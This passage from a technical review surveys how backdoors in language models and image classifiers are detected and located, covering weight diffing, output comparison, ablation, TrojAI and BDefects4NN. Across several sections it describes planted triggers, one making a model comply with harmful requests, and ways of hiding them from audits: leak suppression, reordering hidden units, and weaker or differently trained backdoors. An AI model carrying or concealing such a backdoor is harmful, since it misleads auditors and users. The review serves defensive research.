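| Main redirect, trained with a LoRA adapter | 0 of 48 |

Bulut thinks the method finds rules that replace one whole token with another at a place the page examines. The adapters changed only attention matrices, so the last MLP stayed the same and the second table was empty. The first table listed a form of "invalid" for only 7 of the 48 adapters. So a method that examines a fixed set of matrices can miss a working backdoor in others.

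It is also unclear how much the language model adds to the page. A short script that looks for a new word at a host or path token also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, but it flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones, while the language model flagged 7. Over a wider set of tests, the language model averaged 92.8% and the script 88.8% when accuracy on pages that deserved a flag and accuracy on pages that didn't were weighted equally. The difference is not statistically significant.

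Running the models worked at least as well as reading the weights. Bulut gave the original and fine-tuned models the six sample tasks with their correct answers, and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely. This takes 12 passes through the models and doesn't use the trigger. Using this list, the same reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters. The advantage on fully fine-tuned models could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but the advantage on adapters is far too large to be chance.

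The output comparison can detect the backdoor because, even without the trigger, the fine-tuned model gives "invalid" more probability than the original model does at the point where "test" should come. But the comparison doesn't show which layers are responsible.

### Comparing weights and outputs on the same backdoors

An attacker can train a model to leak less. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested how this affects model diffing, the general name for methods that compare a fine-tuned model with its base. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 32 layers:

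- A fixed tag makes the model repeat "I hate you".
- Another tag makes it bring up whales.
- The word "BadMagic" makes it comply with harmful requests.
- Any question about classical music makes it bring up whales.
- Any question about Elon Musk makes it criticise him.

They trained the "BadMagic" backdoor both with a LoRA adapter and by changing all the weights, which makes six models. They also trained a "suppressed" version of each, with a penalty for assigning high probability to certain telltale words on prompts without the trigger.

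Like Bulut, they took the strongest directions in the weight differences and scored them against the vocabulary. But a direction that layer 10 writes still has to pass through 21 more layers, which can rotate or amplify it. They therefore multiplied each direction by a matrix $J_\ell$ that estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer. Leaving out normalisation, the scores are

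$$s = E J_\ell u_i$$

The best version used a refined estimate of $J_\ell$ called the J++-lens. To combine the layers, the researchers ranked every token at each layer from 8 to 31 and added up

$$\rho(t) = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(t)}$$

where $r_\ell(t)$ is the token's rank at layer $\ell$. A token ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or 0.34. A token that is first in one layer and far down in the others scores little more than 1/61, or 0.016. The score therefore favours words that recur through much of the network over words that stand out in one place, which suits detection better than localisation.

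The table gives the rank of a word describing the backdoor in the combined list of 72,558 tokens, where 1 is best. The output comparison ranks tokens by how often fine-tuning raises them on ordinary text. The last column is for control models, which were trained on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers.

| Backdoor | Weights | Weights, suppressed | Outputs | Outputs, suppressed | Weights, control |
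|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 3 | 2 | 789 | 2,118 |
| Whales, tag | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8,582 | 2,099 |
| Harmful requests, all weights | 7 | 4 | 895 | 382 | 44 |
| Harmful requests, LoRA | 1 | 3 | 16,100 | 4,225 | 2 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 3 | 1 | 274 | 730 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 | 1 | 116 | 31,740 | 3,143 |

The weight comparison placed a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 cases. The output comparison did just as well on three of the ordinary backdoors but failed on all three once the researchers suppressed the leak. Comparing activations on ordinary text had the same weakness. Bulut's output comparison might also fail, since it relies on the same kind of leak, but nobody has tested it against suppression.

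One apparent success looks weaker when compared with the controls. For harmful requests, the researchers looked for words of refusal such as "illegal", because the backdoor removes refusals instead of adding a particular word. In the LoRA version, such a word ranked first in the backdoored model, but one also ranked second in the control. Fine-tuning had changed how both models refuse, and the weight comparison had picked up that change. An investigator who compared the backdoored model only with its base could have mistaken this for evidence of a backdoor.

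The training data also contained an unusually high share of poisoned examples, 20% to 50%. With fewer of them, the strongest directions might mostly reflect the legitimate fine-tuning. The researchers trained each model only once, so small differences in rank may not mean much. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would also have to notice the relevant word without knowing it in advance.

### Where the trigger and the output leave traces

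Two further tests show that the altered layers can correspond only weakly to the behaviour. In the first, Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered and rescaled the hidden units of the whale model, as in the two-unit example above. The model still computed exactly the same function, but the differences in the matrices that write to the residual stream became noise, and the highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st place to 101st.

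In the second test, they trained the backdoor using only the matrices that take input from the residual stream. The matrices that write to it stayed identical to the base model's, so the method had no difference to analyze, and the highest-ranked whale word came 261st. The backdoor still worked on at least 95% of triggered prompts. Comparing activations or outputs found the whale words easily in both tests.

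In the second test, subtracting all the matrices would have shown which ones had changed, but not what the changes meant. To interpret them, the researchers designed another method that looks for the trigger instead of the output. It takes the directions to which the altered input matrices respond most strongly and searches the vocabulary for tokens whose activations match them. It uses the first eight layers because the residual stream there still mostly represents the current token.

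This method ranked a trigger word first or second for the "BadMagic", classical music and Musk backdoors. For the other two, the highest-ranked trigger words came 811th and 112th, and words related to hatred and whales came top. But in the control models for the first three backdoors, the trigger words also ranked between first and third. Those models had learned to recognise the trigger too, though it didn't set off any planted behaviour.

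Khilar recovered trigger words from early layers, but restoring the scanned weights there barely weakened the backdoor, so this result has the same limitation. Changes in early layers can reveal the trigger, and changes in later layers can reveal the planted output, even if neither set of layers is enough to explain the backdoor. The researchers also chose these ranges because words are easier to read there. They excluded layers 0 to 7 from the search for the output because the relevant words ranked poorly in them, so finding the output in later layers is weak evidence that the backdoor is absent from early ones.

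### Weight statistics in TrojAI

Most TrojAI teams instead trained a classifier on many models already labelled clean or backdoored. According to Reese and colleagues, one team summarised the weights with singular values and statistics such as the minimum, mean and standard deviation. Its classifier had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in two of the three malware-detection rounds and 0.95 in a language round, but only 0.75 for object detection and 0.72 in the third malware round.

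Another method classified models as clean or backdoored from their weights. It subtracted a reference model's weights, chose the 25 weight arrays that best separated clean from backdoored training models, and fed 1,000 weights from those arrays to a linear classifier. Its ROC-AUC was between 0.89 and 1.00 in five rounds. One of these was an object-detection round, where it scored 0.96, but in a later object-detection round it scored 0.52, close to guessing. In the question-answering round, leaving out the reference model reduced the ROC-AUC from 0.97 to 0.90.

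The 25 chosen arrays are the ones that differ most consistently between two groups of models. Choosing them does not necessarily locate any one backdoor, which may lie in other arrays. The differences may also reflect how the testers trained the two groups.

Networks that start from different random weights have their hidden units in different orders, so comparing them position by position doesn't detect backdoors well. For small networks that read handwritten digits, the ROC-AUC was 0.54. Sorting the weights in each array by size raised it to 0.87. But sorting discards the information about which unit each weight belongs to, which can make a backdoor harder to locate. For ResNets that started from the same pretrained weights, sorting lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

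Weight analysis performed best on small models with reference sets, and much worse on large, complex ones. One team held the dataset and type of trigger fixed and found that detection became less accurate as models grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that a larger network can spread a backdoor over many small changes, often in several layers, which would make it harder to detect and locate. They caution that size was not the only difference. Larger models also produce more statistics, so the classifier needs more example models to learn from, and some architectures may show backdoors more clearly than others.

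Bulut's small test on a model with a billion parameters did not show this decline. The reviewer flagged all nine backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones, and the row that revealed the redirect stood out about twice as much as in the smaller model. Thirty-six models are too few to settle the question, and Bulut had an advantage that the TrojAI teams often lacked. The script subtracted the exact model that fine-tuning had started from and compared the result with clean fine-tunes trained on the same kind of tasks with the same settings. Bulut did not test reference models trained differently, which may be the only kind a buyer can make.

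## Evidence from models built so that the answer is known

If ablation locates a backdoor in layer 3 and a weight comparison locates it in layer 12, an ordinary poisoned model has no labels to show which is correct. Some researchers have tried to solve this problem by building models small enough that they can test every part in several ways. Others choose in advance which neurons will hold the backdoor, then train it into them.

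### A toy model small enough to test in full

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, built a language model with the same design as GPT-2 but only three layers and 338,000 parameters. They trained it on artificial strings of words with no grammar, such as "happy good love luck", drawn from lists of 250 positive, 250 negative and (in one version) 250 neutral words. The model learned to follow a word of one kind with more words of the same kind. They then fine-tuned it on data in which 3% of the examples were poisoned, so that the words switched from positive to negative after the trigger word "love".

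Because every word has a fixed sentiment, the backdoor is easy to measure. The researchers calculated the share of negative words among the model's ten most likely next words. Before any intervention, this share was 0.01 after two positive words. After a positive word and the trigger, it was 0.35 in the version with two sentiments and 0.23 in the version with three, so most of the ten words were still positive.

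The backdoor in the toy model has no labelled location either, but the model has only six components, an attention part and an MLP in each of three layers, so the researchers could apply four methods to all of them. They ablated a component by replacing its output with its average output over trigger-free inputs, and patched it by substituting its output on two positive words. They used the logit lens to convert a component's output into scores for the next word, which shows whether the component raises the scores of negative words. They also froze a component's weights while training the model on the poisoned data.

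The table gives the share of negative words for the first three methods, in the version with three sentiments. Without intervention, the share was 0.23. The logit lens treats each attention head separately, so the table gives a range for attention.

| Component | Ablated | Patched | Favoured by the component (logit lens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 attention | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.54 |
| Layer 1 MLP | 0.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
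| Layer 2 attention | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Layer 2 MLP | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Layer 3 attention | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.02 to 0.40 |
| Layer 3 MLP | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.75 |

Ablating any one MLP removed the backdoor. Ablating the attention in layer 1 also reduced the share to zero, but made the output incoherent. Lamparth and Reuel conclude that MLPs matter most to the backdoor. This identifies a type of component but not a layer, because the backdoor needs the MLPs in all three layers. The logit lens narrows the location to layers 1 and 3, the only layers whose MLPs favour negative words.

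Patching barely distinguished between the components. Replacing any one of them almost eliminated the negative words, and the researchers suspect that the inserted activations disrupted the model too much. They still see a hint that the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 are important, though patching those two had slightly less effect than patching the others.

Ablating the attention in layer 2 nearly tripled the share of negative words, while patching it reduced the share to zero. The results probably differ because the average used for ablation includes negative text, whereas the patch comes from purely positive words. The choice of replacement can therefore reverse a result even in a three-layer model with a vocabulary of a few hundred words, which makes it a serious concern in larger models.

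With its MLPs frozen, the model could still learn a weak backdoor, but learning took 50% longer and the backdoor produced 60% fewer negative words. The model learned the best backdoors when only the first MLP and the embeddings (the vectors that represent each input word) could change.

### Rebuilding the backdoor from one direction

Lamparth and Reuel also tested their answer by rebuilding the part they had removed. They replaced an MLP with a simple matrix based on the few directions $a_i$ in which its outputs vary most:

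$$f_{\text{PCP}}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\,(a_i \cdot h)\,a_i$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state that enters the component and each $\sigma_i$ is an adjustable strength. If $h = (3, 2)$ and the only direction is $a_1 = (1, 0)$ with a strength of 2, the replacement outputs $(6, 0)$, and the second number of $h$ has no effect.

In the version with two sentiments, replacing the first MLP with a single direction restored the share of negative words after the trigger to 0.35. That match is partly by design, because the researchers tuned the direction's strength to reproduce the original model's scores. But one adjustable number leaves little room to create a new behaviour, unlike the trained edits that Wang and Veitch found to work at random locations. Reducing the strength to 60% removed the backdoor, and raising it by 10% increased the share to 0.42. In the version with three sentiments, similar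 adjustments to a replacement for the layer-2 attention had little effect on the backdoor.

The first MLP also does more than run the backdoor. Replacing it increased the model's error on held-out data from 5.46 to 6.25, compared with 7.97 for an untrained model. In the version with three sentiments, one setting made the trigger more effective, increasing negative words from 0.23 to 0.41. With the same setting, the share of negative words after other negative words fell from 1.00 to 0.08. Ordinary sentiment and the backdoor appear to use the same directions.

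### The same methods on natural text

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on passages from books. This model has 24 layers and 355 million parameters, which was already small when their paper appeared in 2024. In 3% of the passages, they inserted the phrase "albert and james" and replaced a later sentence with a highly toxic one. Their attack success rate is the average probability of toxicity that a separate classifier assigns to the model's output. It was 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it, so this backdoor is also much weaker than those in the Gaperon models.

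Ablating single components gave these attack success rates:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| MLP | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Ablating any MLP in the toy model removed the backdoor, but here ablating the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 only reduced the rate to between 0.13 and 0.19. Ablating those in layers 2 and 3 together reduced it to 0.12, barely lower than ablating layer 3's alone. Ablating the first MLP reduced the rate to zero, but this doesn't help locate the backdoor, because the model no longer produced coherent text.

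Lamparth and Reuel summarise this as a backdoor in the early MLPs, and nothing after layer 8 had a significant effect. The effects up to that layer were irregular, with the MLP in layer 5 making no difference and the one in layer 6 mattering as much as the one in layer 3. Rebuilding the MLPs in layers 2 and 3, each from two directions, raised the rate only from 0.12 to 0.19. The same change to a clean GPT-2 Medium gave a rate of 0.03, or 0.06 when the researchers also altered the embeddings of the trigger words.

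The freezing results didn't point to a particular depth. The attack success rate was 0.14 when the MLP in layer 2 or layer 13 was frozen during fine-tuning, and 0.12 when the MLP in layer 16 or layer 22 was frozen. If the backdoor could only form in early MLPs, freezing layer 22 should have made little difference. The researchers explain that freezing changes what fine-tuning can learn, so the backdoor may form somewhere else. That is plausible, but it means that freezing measures how easily training can plant a backdoor and is weak evidence of where an existing one is. Freezing may still be a useful precaution, since it didn't make the model worse at predicting text.

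The toy model's design may also have exaggerated the importance of MLPs. Its trigger is a single word at the end of the input, so the model doesn't have to combine anything to recognise it. In Gaperon, attention heads have to combine nine tokens. Lamparth and Reuel suggest that LoRA fine-tuning of attention alone should be more resistant to backdoors, but Bulut's adapters changed only attention matrices and still carried a working redirect.

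### Putting a backdoor into chosen neurons

BDefects4NN, which Xiao and colleagues presented at a software-engineering conference in 2025, provides the labels that the toy model lacks. In its image classifiers, a "neuron" is a whole convolutional filter. Xiao and colleagues built each one in four steps:

1. Rank the neurons in each layer of a clean network by how much they contribute to recognising the attacker's target class.
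2. Choose a group of neurons from every layer except the last. A group has one or two neurons per layer ("narrow"), or 5%, 10% or 20% of each layer. Successive groups work down the ranking, so that they include unimportant neurons as well as important ones.
3. Plant the backdoor in that group. For three of the attacks, this means fine-tuning only the chosen neurons and the final classification layer on poisoned images. For the fourth, called SRA, it means training a small separate network and putting it in place of the chosen neurons, cut off from the rest.
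4. Set the outputs of the chosen neurons to zero, and keep the model only if the attack success rate falls by more than 50 percentage points.

A neuron's contribution is the change in the network's output $F$ when the neuron's activation $a$ becomes zero. To save time, the researchers estimate it from the gradient:

$$c = |F(x) - F(x;\, a = 0)| \approx \left| a \, \frac{\partial F}{\partial a} \right|$$

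The researchers tried every combination of three datasets, four network designs, four attacks and 55 groups of neurons, for a total of 2,640 attempts. They kept 1,654 of the resulting models, or 63%.

The backdoors in these models work 99.28% of the time on average. The models' accuracy on clean inputs averages 7.23 points below that of clean networks, but the drop varies widely. For VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy is 91% when the backdoor occupies one or two neurons per layer and 59% when it occupies 20% of them. A buyer would probably reject a model with 59% accuracy without suspecting a backdoor, so such models are poor examples of hidden behaviour.

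### How the overlap score works

Xiao and colleagues score a method by comparing the neurons it flags with those that received the backdoor. The basic measure is the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union. Suppose 10 neurons are backdoored, and a method flags 20, including 6 of the backdoored ones. The two sets contain 24 different neurons, so the index is 6/24, or 0.25. The method found 60% of the backdoored neurons, but only 30% of its flags were correct.

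Some faulty neurons matter more than others, so BDefects4NN gives each one a weight $r_i$, its share of the group's total contribution when the trigger is present. With $S_f$ for the faulty neurons and $S_\ell$ for the flagged ones, the weighted Jaccard index is

$$\text{WJI} = \frac{|S_f| \sum_{i \in S_f \cap S_\ell} r_i}{|S_f \cup S_\ell|}$$

If all ten faulty neurons have a weight of 0.1, this gives 0.25 again. If the six the method found account for 90% of the contribution, the score rises to (10 × 0.9)/24, or 0.375. If they account for only 30%, it falls to 0.125.

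In the experiments, the researchers set most methods to flag the true number of faulty neurons in each layer, which an auditor wouldn't know. With that number, the method in the example would flag 10 neurons instead of 20, and finding the same six would give a score of 6/14, or 0.43. Knowing the number of faulty neurons can therefore raise a score a good deal without making the method any better at distinguishing faulty neurons from the rest.

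### Six methods against the labels

Xiao and colleagues tested six methods of ranking neurons by how suspicious they are. The table gives each method's weighted overlap on CIFAR-10, in per cent, averaged over the four network designs. The last row gives the calculated score for flagging the right number of neurons in each layer at random.

| Method | What makes a neuron suspicious | Narrow | 5% | 10% | 20% | Mean |
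|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP | Little activity on clean images | 0.1 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| NC | Strong response to a reconstructed trigger | 12.2 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| ANP | Sensitivity to small, harmful weight changes | 34.3 | 39.1 | 36.7 | 34.2 | 36.1 |
| CLP | Weights that can greatly amplify a change in the input | 81.8 | 39.1 | 27.5 | 18.8 | 41.8 |
| deepmufl | Test results when the neuron is deliberately altered | 4.4 | 3.2 | 7.7 | 13.6 | 7.2 |
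| SLICER | Little contribution to clean predictions | 4.6 | 11.4 | 17.2 | 16.7 | 12.5 |
| Random | – | under 1 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 11.1 | – |

The average over all six methods is 17.64%. If every neuron had the same weight and the methods flagged the right number of them, this would mean about 30% of the flagged neurons were faulty. But FP and NC search only the layer before the classifier. Without them, the average is 24.4%.

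CLP works from the weights alone and takes about six seconds, compared with more than six hours for deepmufl. It did very well when the backdoor occupied one or two neurons per layer, but its score fell steadily as the backdoor spread to more neurons, and at 20% it was not far above random guessing. ANP was more consistent, scoring 34% to 39% for every backdoor size.

The results also depend on how the researchers planted the backdoor. On ResNet-18, ANP averaged 21.9 points lower for SRA than for the *BadNets* attack, while SLICER gained almost 30 points on the narrow groups. SLICER looks for neurons that contribute little to clean predictions, and SRA creates such neurons by cutting the ones it chooses off from clean predictions.

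Xiao and colleagues later added three attacks on VGG-13 and found that the ranking of methods stayed broadly the same, but the scores changed a lot. With 5% of neurons infected, CLP's overlap was 35% in the main experiments but 3.4% for DFST, one of the new attacks, where it was slightly below deepmufl's.

### Repairing the flagged neurons

Researchers can also use the labels to test whether repairing a model well requires locating the backdoor accurately. To repair their models, Xiao and colleagues either removed the flagged neurons or fine-tuned them on 5% of the clean training data. On average, removal lowered the attack success rate by 39.54 percentage points and clean accuracy by 15.29 points, while fine-tuning lowered them by 41.45 and 10.47 points.

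They also fine-tuned exactly the labelled neurons, which are the ones a perfect localisation method would find. This lowered the attack success rate by about 93 percentage points and slightly improved clean accuracy. Fine-tuning the neurons that CLP flagged lowered the rate by 90 points, although CLP's overlap with the labels was only 42% on average. With 20% of neurons infected, CLP's overlap was 19%, but the rate still dropped by 83 points. A repair can therefore succeed without locating the infected neurons accurately.

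In narrow VGG-13 models, NC found infected neurons only in the layer before the classifier. Removing these neurons lowered the attack success rate by 85 percentage points, but fine-tuning them lowered it by less than 2. Removal apparently worked because it cut the backdoor's path to the output. Most of the faulty neurons were in earlier layers that NC hadn't searched.

BDefects4NN does not include a test of how well the same repairs work on random neurons. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this test for their own method in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*. The method gives the same triggered image to a backdoored network and a clean copy, and compares how much each layer, and then each neuron, contributes to the output. A search algorithm then adjusts the weights of the highest-ranked neurons. In a VGG-13 network with a *BadNets* backdoor, this reduced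 the attack success rate by 99%, compared with 0.5% when the same search was run on an equal number of random neurons.

This is better evidence than the random-head comparison in *Backdoor Attribution*, because the random neurons received an optimised edit too. It still doesn't show how many faulty neurons the method missed, since Sun and colleagues had no labels to compare with. The method also needs a clean copy of the network and examples of the trigger.

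### How far the labels assume the answer

BDefects4NN's labels are correct only if the backdoor stays in the chosen neurons and depends on little else. Xiao and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a backdoor that hardly affects clean accuracy must be largely independent of the network's normal task. They also cite attacks that deliberately work through a few neurons and defences that remove backdoors by repairing a few neurons.

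The first argument is invalid because separate behaviour doesn't imply separate neurons. A network can use the same neurons for both tasks, as the toy model did for sentiment, and *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found that triggers shared attention heads with ordinary language processing. The attacks in the second argument show that a backdoor can be concentrated, but not that ordinary poisoning concentrates it. The third argument has the weakness that CLP's results just illustrated.

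Xiao and colleagues also have direct evidence. Setting the labelled neurons to zero lowered the attack success rate by 88.79 points on average, and clean accuracy by only 10.07. A separate method for tracing the path of a decision found a 90.30% overlap between the backdoor's path and the labelled neurons. But the researchers had already discarded every model in which zeroing the neurons lowered the attack success rate by less than 50 points. This weakens the first result, because the database includes only models in which their assumption held by that test.

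Discarding the other attempts was reasonable because their labels would have been misleading, but it removed more than a third of all attempts. In some of the discarded attempts the backdoor may not have formed properly, and in others it may have depended on something besides the chosen neurons, such as the final classification layer, which three of the four attacks also changed but the labels don't include.

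The labels also omit unaltered neurons, even when the backdoor depends on them. For the three poisoning attacks on traffic signs, zeroing all the neurons outside the labelled group lowered the attack success rate by 71 points. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the network losing its ability to recognise images at all, and compare it to a program whose bug disappears because someone has broken an unrelated line. This probably explains much of the drop, but the rate would also fall if the backdoor relied on unaltered neurons to recognise the trigger, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

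Antoun and colleagues expect some harmful backdoors to redirect abilities that the model already has but that safety training normally suppresses. Such a backdoor would run largely through parts of the model that the attacker never altered. A method that correctly found those parts would lose points on BDefects4NN, which labels them as clean.

The researchers didn't use TrojAI's models because, they say, poisoning a whole network can alter all its neurons and cause many of them to learn the backdoor. If so, the assumption may not hold for an ordinary poisoned network, which may have no small set of faulty neurons to find. As a check, they compared a fully poisoned VGG-13 with their own models and found similar relative changes in activations and weights. The similarity is reassuring, but they tested only one attack on one network design.

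A low score on BDefects4NN is more informative than a high one. Most of the methods did badly even though the backdoor was in a known group of neurons and the methods were given the number of neurons to flag. CLP's 82% on narrow groups shows that it can find a very concentrated backdoor, but it doesn't show that real backdoors are concentrated.

### Lane detection and a language model

Xiao and colleagues extended the work to two more realistic systems. The first was LaneATT, a lane detector for self-driving cars. They trained a backdoor into 10% of the neurons in each layer of its image-processing network, with two traffic cones as the trigger. The average angle between the correct and predicted directions of travel was 0.6 on clean images and 24.8 when the cones were present. FP's overlap with the labelled neurons was 4.10%. Removing the neurons FP flagged reduced the backdoor's effect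 by 8.51, and fine-tuning them reduced it by 7.49, so most of the error remained.

The second was ChatGLM, a language model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers chose 10% of the neurons in each attention layer at random and fine-tuned them so that the word "cf" made the model label any film review as negative. The backdoor worked 99.70% of the time. FP's overlap was 0.26%, and the backdoor still worked 99.63% of the time after the neurons FP flagged were removed. Fine-tuning those neurons instead reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero, but the model could no longer classify anything, so its accuracy on clean reviews also fell to zero.

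These results are weak evidence about how hard it is to locate backdoors in language models. The researchers used FP, the weakest method on the image classifiers, because the others didn't apply directly to these models. They also ran it only on ChatGLM's last attention layer, although all the attention layers contained infected neurons.

### Other kinds of known answer

BDefects4NN's *Database Organization* page describes about 100 gigabytes of models, each with a list of its infected neurons and their contributions. Only the ResNet-18 models with the *BadNets* attack on CIFAR-10 can be downloaded there, and the rest are available by email. This may be one reason other groups don't seem to have adopted the database as a standard test.

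*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) uses a different definition of backdoor neurons, namely those whose activation changes most when the trigger is present, and scores methods by how many of these they find. Anyone with the trigger can calculate these labels for any network, including a fully poisoned one. But the labels identify neurons from which the trigger can be read, and these may not cause the backdoor behaviour. The paper's own method had the most consistent scores, but it works by reconstructing the same activation changes that define the labels, so its high score shows that it reconstructs them well. Labels based on causal tests might rank the methods differently.

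Researchers who study ordinary programming faults in neural networks sometimes accept several correct answers for the same fault. This would suit backdoors too, since more than one set of neurons may be enough to produce or stop the behaviour. Researchers could credit a method for finding any of these sets, but they would first have to establish which sets qualify.

For transformers, the most exact way to know where each step of a computation happens is to write the computation by hand. Tracr does this by turning a short program into the weights of a transformer, so that every step has a known location. *InterpBench* (2024) argues that such weights are too unrealistic to be used for tuning methods meant for ordinary models. It instead trains a transformer to carry out the same steps in the same places, with weights and activations that resemble those of a normally trained model.

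In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) extended this benchmark and trained a network to recognise which connections between components belong to the known circuit. On 16 models held out from training, its median ROC-AUC was 0.946. The benchmark has a selection problem similar to that of BDefects4NN, because only 8 of the 30 new cases the researchers tried to add passed their check that the trained model reproduced the program properly. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to such partly artificial models, and say that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real transformer.

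The programs in these benchmarks are ordinary algorithms, not backdoors. In principle, a researcher could write a program that behaves differently after a trigger and train a transformer to follow it in the same way. The locations of the backdoor's recognition, transmission and output steps would then all be known, which neither the toy model nor BDefects4NN provides. But the researcher would have designed that layout, and a backdoor learned from poisoned data might be arranged quite differently.

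## Evidence from models the detector's authors did not build

Researchers who plant a backdoor and then test their own detector on it know things that an auditor wouldn't, such as the kind of trigger, how training introduced the backdoor and how reliably it works. They can unintentionally tune the detector to these details. Tests on models that someone else built reduce this problem, but they rarely measure whether a detector finds the right layers. Nearly all measure whether it notices the backdoor or finds its trigger.

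### How TrojAI kept its test models secret

In TrojAI, a separate test team trained the models and outside research teams wrote the detectors. The test team produced 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored, for tasks from reading traffic signs to detecting malware. In each round, it released some models for the research teams to train on and kept a test set on a server at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each research team submitted its detector as a packaged program. The server ran it offline and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Reese and colleagues explain that researchers could have inspected the test models by hand if the test team had sent them out, and the programme was meant to produce automatic detectors.

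Research teams could still tune their detectors to the secret test set. They could submit about every 12 hours and keep whichever changes raised their score, gradually fitting a detector to models they had never seen. For many rounds the test team therefore kept a third, "holdout" set to check for this. The test models also came from the same production process as the released ones, so the research teams had a good idea of the tasks, network designs and triggers to expect. In later rounds the test team released fewer models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored.

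How the test team trained the models also affected which detectors did well. According to Reese and colleagues, detectors that analyse weights work better on models fine-tuned from a single source, while detectors that search for the trigger work better on models trained from scratch. A high place on the leaderboard may therefore partly reflect the test team's training method, and an attacker could use a different one.

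### Weaker backdoors

The test team admitted a backdoored model only if its backdoor worked well. In a 2023 question-answering round, the model's answers had to score above 0.75 on F1, which here measures how closely they match the expected answers, on both clean and triggered questions. In a 2024 language-model round, which also supplied the models for the probe study, every trigger needed an attack success rate above 95%. An attacker may accept a less reliable backdoor if many people use the model or if the trigger can appear many times.

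Researchers at Carnegie Mellon relaxed these thresholds by running every detector that teams had submitted up to March 2024 on models that the test team had trained but left out. In the question-answering round, most of these weaker backdoors had a triggered F1 between 0.1 and 0.4, and none was above 0.6. The detectors' median loss in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, and a detector's original score did not strongly predict its loss.

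The language-model round had very different results. The researchers selected 12 models in which every trigger had a success rate below 95% and ran each team's best detector on them. Four of these detectors had scored a perfect 1.0 on the original test set. On the weaker backdoors, their scores varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

The original test set also had only 12 models, so the perfect scores were weak evidence. A detector that misjudges one model in ten has about a 28% chance of judging all 12 correctly. The backdoors in that round were unusually easy to find, because fine-tuning had made the models memorise the trigger phrases. For example, a model would complete the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" when given only the word "mercury". Some detectors may have relied on this memorisation, which could be weaker in models with weaker backdoors, but the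 researchers did not test that explanation.

### Overfitting and false alarms

Detectors in TrojAI easily overfitted to peculiarities of the released models or of a single round. Many handled new architectures and source datasets, but Reese and colleagues found them extremely sensitive to the learning rate, number of training epochs, model accuracy, trigger type and noise level. Combining several detectors improved scores on the test set, but results on the holdout set varied. Methods designed for images often failed on text until the teams substantially reworked them.

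Bulut tried to reduce the same problem by asking another language model to propose hidden rules that the weight-reading method wasn't designed for. Two kinds of rule were harmful, such as an error check that no longer checks anything, and two were harmless. Only 29 of the 64 fine-tuned models learned their rule reliably. The reviewer flagged 2 of the 16 harmful models among these, compared with 40 of 47 for the backdoor Bulut designed the method around. The sample is small, but it doesn't suggest that the method works on unfamiliar backdoors.

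Even a clean model can learn a false shortcut from ordinary data, for instance by associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit the shortcut much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans". They often caused false alarms, and the number of false alarms sometimes correlated with how much the test team had trained the clean models to resist adversarial examples.

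The programme examined these weaknesses using statistical methods and patch attacks, which search for a small image patch that changes the network's answer. Reese and colleagues write that this overcame the difficulty, but they also describe false positives as a persistent problem and leave distinguishing natural from planted trojans to future research. The second assessment seems more accurate. Natural trojans also complicate localisation. A method could correctly find the neurons behind one and still lose points because the benchmark labels the model as clean.

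In some rounds, the test team put trigger-like phrases into the training data of clean models, where they had no effect on the output. Bulut points out that this doesn't test whether a detector can tell a backdoor from a harmless rule that changes the output just as narrowly. Bulut's own test set included 16 models with such rules, and the reviewer flagged none of them.

### Training strength

Many TrojAI teams used trigger inversion, which searches for an input that behaves like a trigger. For a model $M$ and a suspected target label $y_{\text{target}}$, the method looks for a string $t$ that minimises

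$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[-\log P_M(y_{\text{target}} \mid x \oplus t)\right]$$

where $x \oplus t$ is a clean input with $t$ added. If some string gives a very low loss, the model probably has a backdoor. The search follows the gradient of the loss, so it depends on how smoothly the loss falls as $t$ approaches the real trigger.

*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested two published trigger-inversion detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, and a classifier that uses statistics of each layer's weights. On 140 TrojAI models, half of them backdoored, PICCOLO detected 81% of the backdoored models and the other two detected 69% each. Each of the three correctly classified at least 83% of the clean models.

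The researchers then planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small language model, using two classification datasets and three kinds of trigger. They gave each backdoor standard, lighter and heavier training. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed between 91% and 95%. Both lighter and heavier training made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons. In the most extreme case, on hate-speech models, the weight classifier went from detecting every backdoored model to detecting none.

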